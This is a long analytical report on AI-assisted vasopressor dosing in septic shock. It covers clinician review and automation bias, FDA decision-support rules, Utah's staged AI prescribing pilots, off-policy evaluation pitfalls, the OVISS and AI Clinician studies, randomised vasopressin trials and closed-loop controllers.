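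Festor and colleagues describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma". A model that is better than doctors on average will sometimes recommend doses that look wrong to them. Some of these doses will be improvements and others will be mistakes, and a doctor who is given no reason for the advice may be unable to tell which. Refusing every surprising dose loses most of the model's benefit, while accepting them all removes the protection of clinical review. Festor and colleagues rightly say that doctors will need to think critically about such advice, but a doctor cannot tell from this which surprising dose to accept.

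*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, points out that a doctor cannot settle a disagreement with an algorithm as two doctors can, by explaining their reasoning to each other. The review also found that most authors expect physicians to remain responsible for the consequences even when they delegate tasks to AI.

A doctor may be able to rule out a dangerous dose without knowing the best one. Someone who cannot choose between 0.10 and 0.15 may immediately recognize that 0.786 is wrong for a patient with high blood pressure. This check takes less time than forming a full opinion and preserves some control. But it catches only errors that are obvious at the bedside, and a fixed rule that compares dose with blood pressure could catch many of the same ones without the risk of fatigue. Clinician review adds most when clinicians have information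 that the software lacks.

Doctors who rarely choose a dose themselves may gradually become worse at judging one, and training could help them keep that ability. Guidance from the University of York describes clinicians as supervisors of AI as well as users, and calls for training in core clinical skills and in the limitations of AI.

Habli and colleagues wanted judgements about responsibility to include developers and safety engineers as well as doctors, and they argued that a safety case must cover the clinician and the software together. The experiments support the second point, because the same advice can be fairly safe with one group of users and dangerous with another.

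### How US rules treat software that a clinician can review

In the United States, whether a clinician can review the advice also affects whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). To qualify, software must meet four criteria. The fourth is that its purpose must include letting health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

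Software that meets all four criteria is exempt from regulation as a device. The FDA regulates the rest, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The law firm Frier Levitt explains that the FDA recommends developers satisfy the fourth criterion by stating in plain language the software's intended use, its patient population, its required inputs, and how they developed and validated the algorithm.

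The FDA revised its clinical decision support guidance twice in January 2026, and the current version is dated January 29. One change makes it clearer that software can offer a single recommendation and still qualify for the exemption, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. This matters for dose recommenders, which usually give one dose rather than a list of options.

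A vasopressor recommender would probably still count as a device. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it when judging whether a professional can independently review the advice. Treating septic shock is urgent, and a system that set the pump itself would also be highly automated.

The fourth criterion concerns the software's purpose, not how carefully clinicians review its advice in practice. A developer could publish a clear account of the algorithm that busy doctors never read. In the Ohio State study, participants had the patient's data in front of them and still followed misleading predictions. Access to the basis for a recommendation therefore makes review possible but is poor evidence that clinicians review the advice. A test with deliberately wrong recommendations, like the one in the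 simulated ward, would be much better evidence.

### Utah's plan to reduce physician review in stages

In October 2026, Utah began testing how much it could reduce physician review. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists three new pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The state had already allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Renewal is a narrower task than a first prescription because a clinician has already chosen the drug, but the AI still has to detect when a patient should stop taking it.

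*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an acne pilot run by Nolla Health. Its AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and physicians review its choices in three stages.

| Patients | What the physician does | Whom the review can protect |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | That patient |
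| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | That patient, if the review is quick enough, and later patients |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Mainly later patients |

Physicians therefore check every prescription at first and eventually monitor the system as a whole. The schedule is broadly sensible because it relaxes review only as experience accumulates, but the early stages cannot rule out uncommon errors. If physicians find no harmful prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. After 500 patients without one, that upper limit falls to about 0.6 percent.

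These limits assume that physicians notice every harmful prescription. If they noticed only half, the limits would double to about 6 and 1.2 percent. The physicians review prescriptions that the AI has already written, and this order produced the most over-reliance in the experiments. A low rejection rate could therefore mean either that the AI prescribes well or that the physicians defer to it. The state could distinguish the two by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

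A weekly sample can also miss a problem for some time. If 1 percent of prescriptions were harmful and a physician checked 50 each week, the physician would have a 60 percent chance of finding none in a given week.

That schedule may be acceptable for acne, because the short list limits how much harm a bad choice can do and a patient whose skin reacts badly can usually stop the treatment. It would not work for norepinephrine, where a wrong dose could cause a stroke long before a physician reviewed it.

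## What vasopressor studies show about patient outcomes

No study seems to have compared deaths among real patients treated with and without a particular safety control on a vasopressor recommender. In the simulated ward, doctors treating a mannequin stopped most of the unsafe doses. Jia and colleagues counted sudden dose changes, and Festor and colleagues counted choices they had defined as unsafe. The studies that estimate deaths compare a model's policy with clinicians' usual treatment, and nearly all use past records.

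### How a few patients can decide an estimate

Importance weighting, a common form of off-policy evaluation, relies on patients whose clinicians happened to do what the policy recommends. If that treatment was unusual, the patient counts for more, to stand in for similar patients who received something else. Each patient *i* gets a weight:

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

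Here π is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action *a*<sub>t</sub> in state *s*<sub>t</sub>, and *b* is the probability that a clinician would. The weight is the product of the ratios π/*b* over all decision steps. *G*<sub>i</sub> is patient *i*'s total reward, and the estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of these rewards across patients.

Suppose five invented patients each have three decision steps and a reward of +100 for survival or −100 for death. The policy always recommends a single dose, so π is 1 when the clinician gave that dose and 0 otherwise.

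| Patient | Clinicians who would give the recorded dose at each step | Matched the policy throughout | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 80%, 80% | Yes | 1.95 | Died |
| B | 50%, 80%, 50% | Yes | 5 | Died |
| C | 10%, 20%, 50% | Yes | 100 | Survived |
| D | 50%, 50%, 80% | No | 0 | Survived |
| E | 80%, 50%, 50% | No | 0 | Died |

Two of the three patients who received the recommended treatment died, yet the policy's estimated value is 87, equivalent to more than 93 percent survival. The estimate is this high because Patient C, who survived, has 94 percent of the total weight. If Patient C had died, the estimate would have been −100.

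Larger studies have a milder form of the same problem. For example, the score of Sun and Tang's hourly policy depended on a small fraction of the test patients. The weights also depend on *b*, which researchers have to estimate. If clinicians would actually give C's first dose 20 percent of the time instead of 10, C's weight would halve.

### Why the sickest patients distort the comparison

Doctors give more vasopressor to sicker patients, who are more likely to die whatever treatment they receive. Severity is therefore a confounder, meaning that it affects both the treatment and the outcome. In the following invented example, a drug lowers the death rate in both mild and severe illness.

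| | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Severe illness | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All patients | 20 of 100 (20%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |

Across all patients, the drug seems to double the death rate, because most of the people who received it were severely ill. Researchers can correct for this by comparing similarly ill patients, but only as far as the records show how ill each patient was.

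SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* describes a study of patients who received vasopressin, a second drug that doctors add when norepinephrine is not enough. Patients who were on 28 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute when they started vasopressin had nearly twice the odds of dying as those on 9 micrograms. The higher dose may have done some harm, but it is also a sign of more severe shock.

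### The AI Clinician's claims about survival

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues reported that off-policy evaluation gave the AI Clinician's policy a higher average value than the clinicians' treatment, and that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

The second claim is weak evidence because confounding can produce the same pattern. In the example above, a policy of never giving the drug would match the 100 untreated patients, who died at half the rate of the others. The policy would look excellent even though more patients would die if doctors followed it. The AI Clinician's policy is more sensible, but a chart of deaths against mismatched doses cannot show by how much.

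The first claim is better supported because importance weighting compares patients in similar states. But the weighting cannot correct for anything the 48 features leave out, and a few heavily weighted patients can dominate the estimate. These limits also apply to the penalised version of the system.

Critics also objected to using 90-day survival as the objective, because it is only loosely connected to the dose given in any one four-hour period. Komorowski and colleagues' defence of survival as the goal is convincing, but it does not show that the policy would achieve that goal, though a proof of concept does not need to show this.

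### OVISS and a narrower question

The largest recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), trained a model for a much narrower task, deciding when to start vasopressin in patients already on norepinephrine. Guidelines recommend adding vasopressin when blood pressure stays too low, but no trial has established the best time to start it.

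The researchers used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. They trained and tuned the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, kept another 628 from the same hospitals for validation, and then evaluated it on 10,217 patients from Boston, Pittsburgh and a group of 208 hospitals across the United States. They divided each record into one-hour steps, for up to 120 hours after shock began. At each step the model chose whether to start vasopressin.

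The clinical review site The Bottom Line's *OVISS* lists the points that made up the reward:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient survives the hour | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| MAP rises from below 65 mmHg to at least 65 over the next four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
| SOFA score for organ failure falls over the next six hours | +3 |
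| Patient dies | −20 |

The next table compares the model with clinicians in the three external datasets. All rows except the first show medians at the time clinicians started vasopressin or the model would have started it.

| | Clinicians | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received vasopressin or would have | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
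| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The difference in timing is small, so the main change is that the model would treat many more patients, including less severely ill ones.

The reward may be part of the reason. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and allows staff to reduce norepinephrine, and the reward gives a point for each. The SOFA score includes the vasopressor dose, so reducing norepinephrine can earn three more points. Five hours in which both SOFA and norepinephrine fall are worth 20 points, enough to cancel the penalty for a death. The Bottom Line describes another odd consequence, which is that a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44 hours.

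The model scored 31 points higher than clinicians when evaluated with importance weighting (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 Californian validation patients, the difference was 15 points, but the interval (−48 to 129) was too wide to show whether the model was better or worse than clinicians.

The Bottom Line argues that the method favours clear-cut cases, because clinicians and the model agree on those most often. The weights are meant to correct for this by counting rare agreements more heavily, but this works only if the records contain enough of them. The reviewer also noted that the OVISS researchers did not report how accurately they estimated clinicians' choices, which the weights depend on.

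### What the odds ratio of 0.81 measures

A second analysis, which did not use the reward, produced the result that attracted the most attention. For each hour, Kalimouttou and colleagues recorded whether the clinician's action matched the model's recommendation, then compared the odds of death in hospital, adjusting for the patient's recorded condition and treatment over time. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). It was also associated with about half the odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support, but not with the need for a ventilator.

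About 41 percent of the external patients died. If the odds ratio of 0.81 applied to the whole hospital stay, which is a simplification, it would lower that figure to about 36 percent. That is a relative fall of 12 percent in the risk of death, rather than 19 percent, because the ratio compares odds, not risks.

Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the model also recommended it, only 338 (14 percent) started it in the hour the model chose. Most of the agreement between clinicians and the model must therefore come from hours other than these matching starts.

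Confounding can make the model look better or worse than it is. Once the model has recommended vasopressin, the patients whose doctors give it tend to be sicker, which makes the model look worse. Before that point, doctors agree with the model by giving no vasopressin, and these hours tend to come from less ill patients, which makes the model look better. Staff may also decide not to add drugs for a patient who is close to death. If the model would have recommended vasopressin, that patient counts as a disagreement followed by a death, even though withholding the drug didn't cause the death.

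The researchers adjusted for many recorded differences, but their data did not include the source of the infection or how soon surgeons dealt with it. They suggested that early vasopressin might be a sign of closer monitoring, which could improve survival even if the drug had no effect.

They also calculated that a missing factor would have to be linked to both agreement and death by a ratio of at least 1.46 to explain the whole association. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would make the result statistically insignificant. Neither ratio is very high for intensive care. In the study that SCCM describes, each extra 1 mmol/L of lactate when vasopressin began was associated with 16 percent higher mortality, so a difference of 3 mmol/L would correspond to a ratio of about 1.56.

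The association also weakened when the researchers changed the analysis.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main result, three external datasets | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Pittsburgh patients, with hospital and unit characteristics added | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Later rewards count for less (γ of 0.95 instead of 0.99) | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour steps | Not significant |
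| Equal weight for each part of the reward | Not significant |

None of these changes shows that the main result is wrong, and the Pittsburgh analysis had fewer patients. But if early vasopressin saves lives, the benefit probably shouldn't depend on dividing the records into one-hour steps.

### Two rules that both looked good

*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (De Nadal, 2026) covers 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute and to withhold it below that dose. When staff followed the protocol, 30.6 percent of patients died in hospital, compared with 52.6 percent when they did not. The difference remained after adjustment for severity.

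The OVISS model would often break that protocol, because at least half of its recommended starts were at norepinephrine doses of 0.20 or lower. Following either the protocol or the model was associated with fewer deaths, although they give opposite advice for many patients. One explanation is that staff follow protocols more closely when a patient's illness is straightforward.

The conflict is only partial, because 38 of the 57 patients treated against the protocol had no vasopressin despite needing a high dose of norepinephrine, and many of those cases would probably have gone against the OVISS model's recommendations too. The other 19 patients started vasopressin early. Nine of them developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, compared with five of the 38 who went without. These groups are very small, and de Nadal warns against reading cause and effect into any of the results.

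In CHEST Physician's *study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians, but does show that patients do better with earlier vasopressin. She is right about reinforcement learning, but her claim about earlier vasopressin goes further than a study of past records can support.

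There is also little evidence that hospitals need the model to get whatever benefit exists. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared it with three simple rules, and all three did worse than clinicians. But those rules started vasopressin late, for instance when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7. A more informative comparison would have been a rule to start vasopressin at 0.20, the median dose at which the model started it.

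The study's closest equivalent to an early rule was giving everyone vasopressin two hours after shock began. This policy had no clear association with death (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). The researchers included it as a check that should find no effect, which is a strange choice for a study that favours early vasopressin, since a real benefit from starting early might also appear under this policy. The result is consistent with the idea that choosing the right patient matters, but also with early vasopressin having little effect.

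### How two options limit the harm

The model's narrow task is an internal control that restricts the permitted treatments. The model doesn't choose doses or recommend stopping a drug, so it can't recommend a tenfold overdose or a sudden withdrawal, as the AI Clinician could. A doctor can also check a single yes-or-no recommendation more easily than a pair of doses.

The model can still recommend starting vasopressin in a patient who should not have it. The drug narrows blood vessels, which in some patients cuts off blood to the fingers or the bowel. In the external datasets, the model would have given it to 5,698 more patients than clinicians did. If one in 100 of these additional patients had a serious complication, about 57 would be harmed, and nobody would notice anything unusual about the recommendations that caused the harm.

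The Bottom Line points out that the training method did not penalise the model for choosing actions that clinicians had never taken in a similar state. This is less dangerous with two options than with 25, but starting vasopressin in a mildly ill patient may be one of those actions. A minimum count of past cases, like the AI Clinician's, would have been easy to add.

### What randomised trials of vasopressin have found

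A randomised trial deals with confounding by assigning treatment by chance, so sicker patients are equally likely to be in either group. In the Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial (VASST), 35.4 percent of patients given vasopressin with norepinephrine died within 28 days, compared with 39.3 percent on norepinephrine alone, according to *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock*. The trial had 778 patients, so its result is compatible with anything from about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients with vasopressin to three more.

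*Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports a larger difference among VASST's less severely ill patients (26.5 percent against 35.7 percent). This is the best randomised support for the OVISS model's tendency to recommend treatment in milder shock. However, the difference between mild and severe patients could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

A second trial, VANISH, tested treatment closer to the model's advice. Its patients started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. Fewer of them needed kidney support, which agrees with OVISS, but VANISH did not find fewer deaths overall.

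*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as an example, reports that trials of vasopressin and similar drugs together give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). The guide therefore treats the size of the OVISS result with caution. The OVISS odds ratio is roughly equivalent to a 12 percent relative fall in the risk of death, which is at the optimistic end of that range.

*Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients* also found a smaller effect. It imitated a trial by defining the treatments in advance and using the records of 3,105 patients to estimate what would have happened if everyone had received each one. Estimated deaths in intensive care within 30 days were 18.45 percent with early vasopressin and 19.34 percent with none, and the benefit was greater at norepinephrine doses below 0.25. This result supports earlier treatment, but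 the difference is only about one death avoided for every 110 patients. Factors missing from the records could also have confounded the estimate.

### The trials of an earlier start

A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho should give a more direct answer. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes how the hospitals switch repeatedly between two strategies for adding vasopressin. Staff are advised to add it when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute of norepinephrine under one strategy, and 0.4 under the other. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

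Biotech Hunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists 2,050 participants and a date of 31 July 2026 for completing the main data collection. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

The two thresholds fall on either side of the OVISS model's median of 0.20, and the higher one is close to the clinicians' 0.37. If the lower threshold reduces deaths, the case for starting earlier will be much stronger. The trial still won't show that the model times treatment better than a nurse using a fixed threshold, because the model doesn't guide any patient's treatment. More deaths at the lower threshold would be strong evidence against the model, which recommends treating 87 percent of patients.

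If VASSPR finds no difference, the result will be harder to interpret. Clinicians can ignore the assigned threshold, which makes the two groups more alike. The trial may also be too small. A simple trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 41 to 36 percent, and VASSPR has about 1,000.

A smaller trial at the Cleveland Clinic tests whether doctors act on software prompts, which a recommender would depend on. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock (CASPER-Pilot)* describes prompts in the health record that suggest vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is either 10 to 20 or 20 to 35 micrograms a minute. For an 80 kg patient, 20 micrograms a minute is 0.25 micrograms per kilogram a minute. The trial has a target of about 300 randomised patients and is listed as still enrolling.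 Its prompts use fixed thresholds, not a learned model.

To test the OVISS model itself, researchers would need to randomly assign patients to its advice, a simple early threshold or usual care. The comparison with the simple threshold would show whether the machine learning adds anything.

### Prospective tests and closed-loop controllers

Doctors do not seem to have used the AI Clinician's advice to treat real patients in any trial published by December 2026, and the simulated ward is the nearest substitute. By September 2021, researchers had published 73 studies of data-driven systems for guiding fluids and vasopressors in sepsis or predicting septic shock, and four of the simpler systems had already reached trials that affected patients' care. One guided the gradual withdrawal of treatment and had only a small learned part. Two others guided fluids with a monitor based on a known relationship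 between pulse pressure and the volume of blood the heart pumps. The 26 studies of reinforcement learning among the 73 all used virtual patients.

A closed-loop controller goes further than a recommender, because it reads the blood pressure and adjusts the pump itself. It doesn't have to be a learned system. The closed-loop vasopressor controllers that researchers have tried on patients have mostly used written formulas or rules. A very simple one would be

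$$d_t=d_{t-1}+k\,(\text{target}-\text{MAP}_t)$$

where *d*<sub>t</sub> is the norepinephrine dose and *k* sets how strongly the controller reacts. In an invented example, *k* is 0.002, the target is 65 and the controller acts every minute. At a MAP of 55, it raises the dose by 0.02. If the sensor fails and reads 20, it raises the dose by 0.09 every minute, and after ten minutes a patient whose pressure was normal is receiving an extra 0.9.

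This controller therefore needs external limits: a maximum dose, a cap on each dose change, and a rule that holds the dose steady and calls a nurse when a reading is implausible. A learned controller would need the same limits. The formula's advantage is that an engineer can calculate in advance how it will respond to any reading, including a false one.

Studies usually judge a vasopressor controller by how closely it keeps blood pressure to the target. Close control could reduce nurses' work and the time patients spend with very low pressure, but it is weak evidence of better survival, since trials comparing blood pressure targets in sepsis found no difference in deaths.
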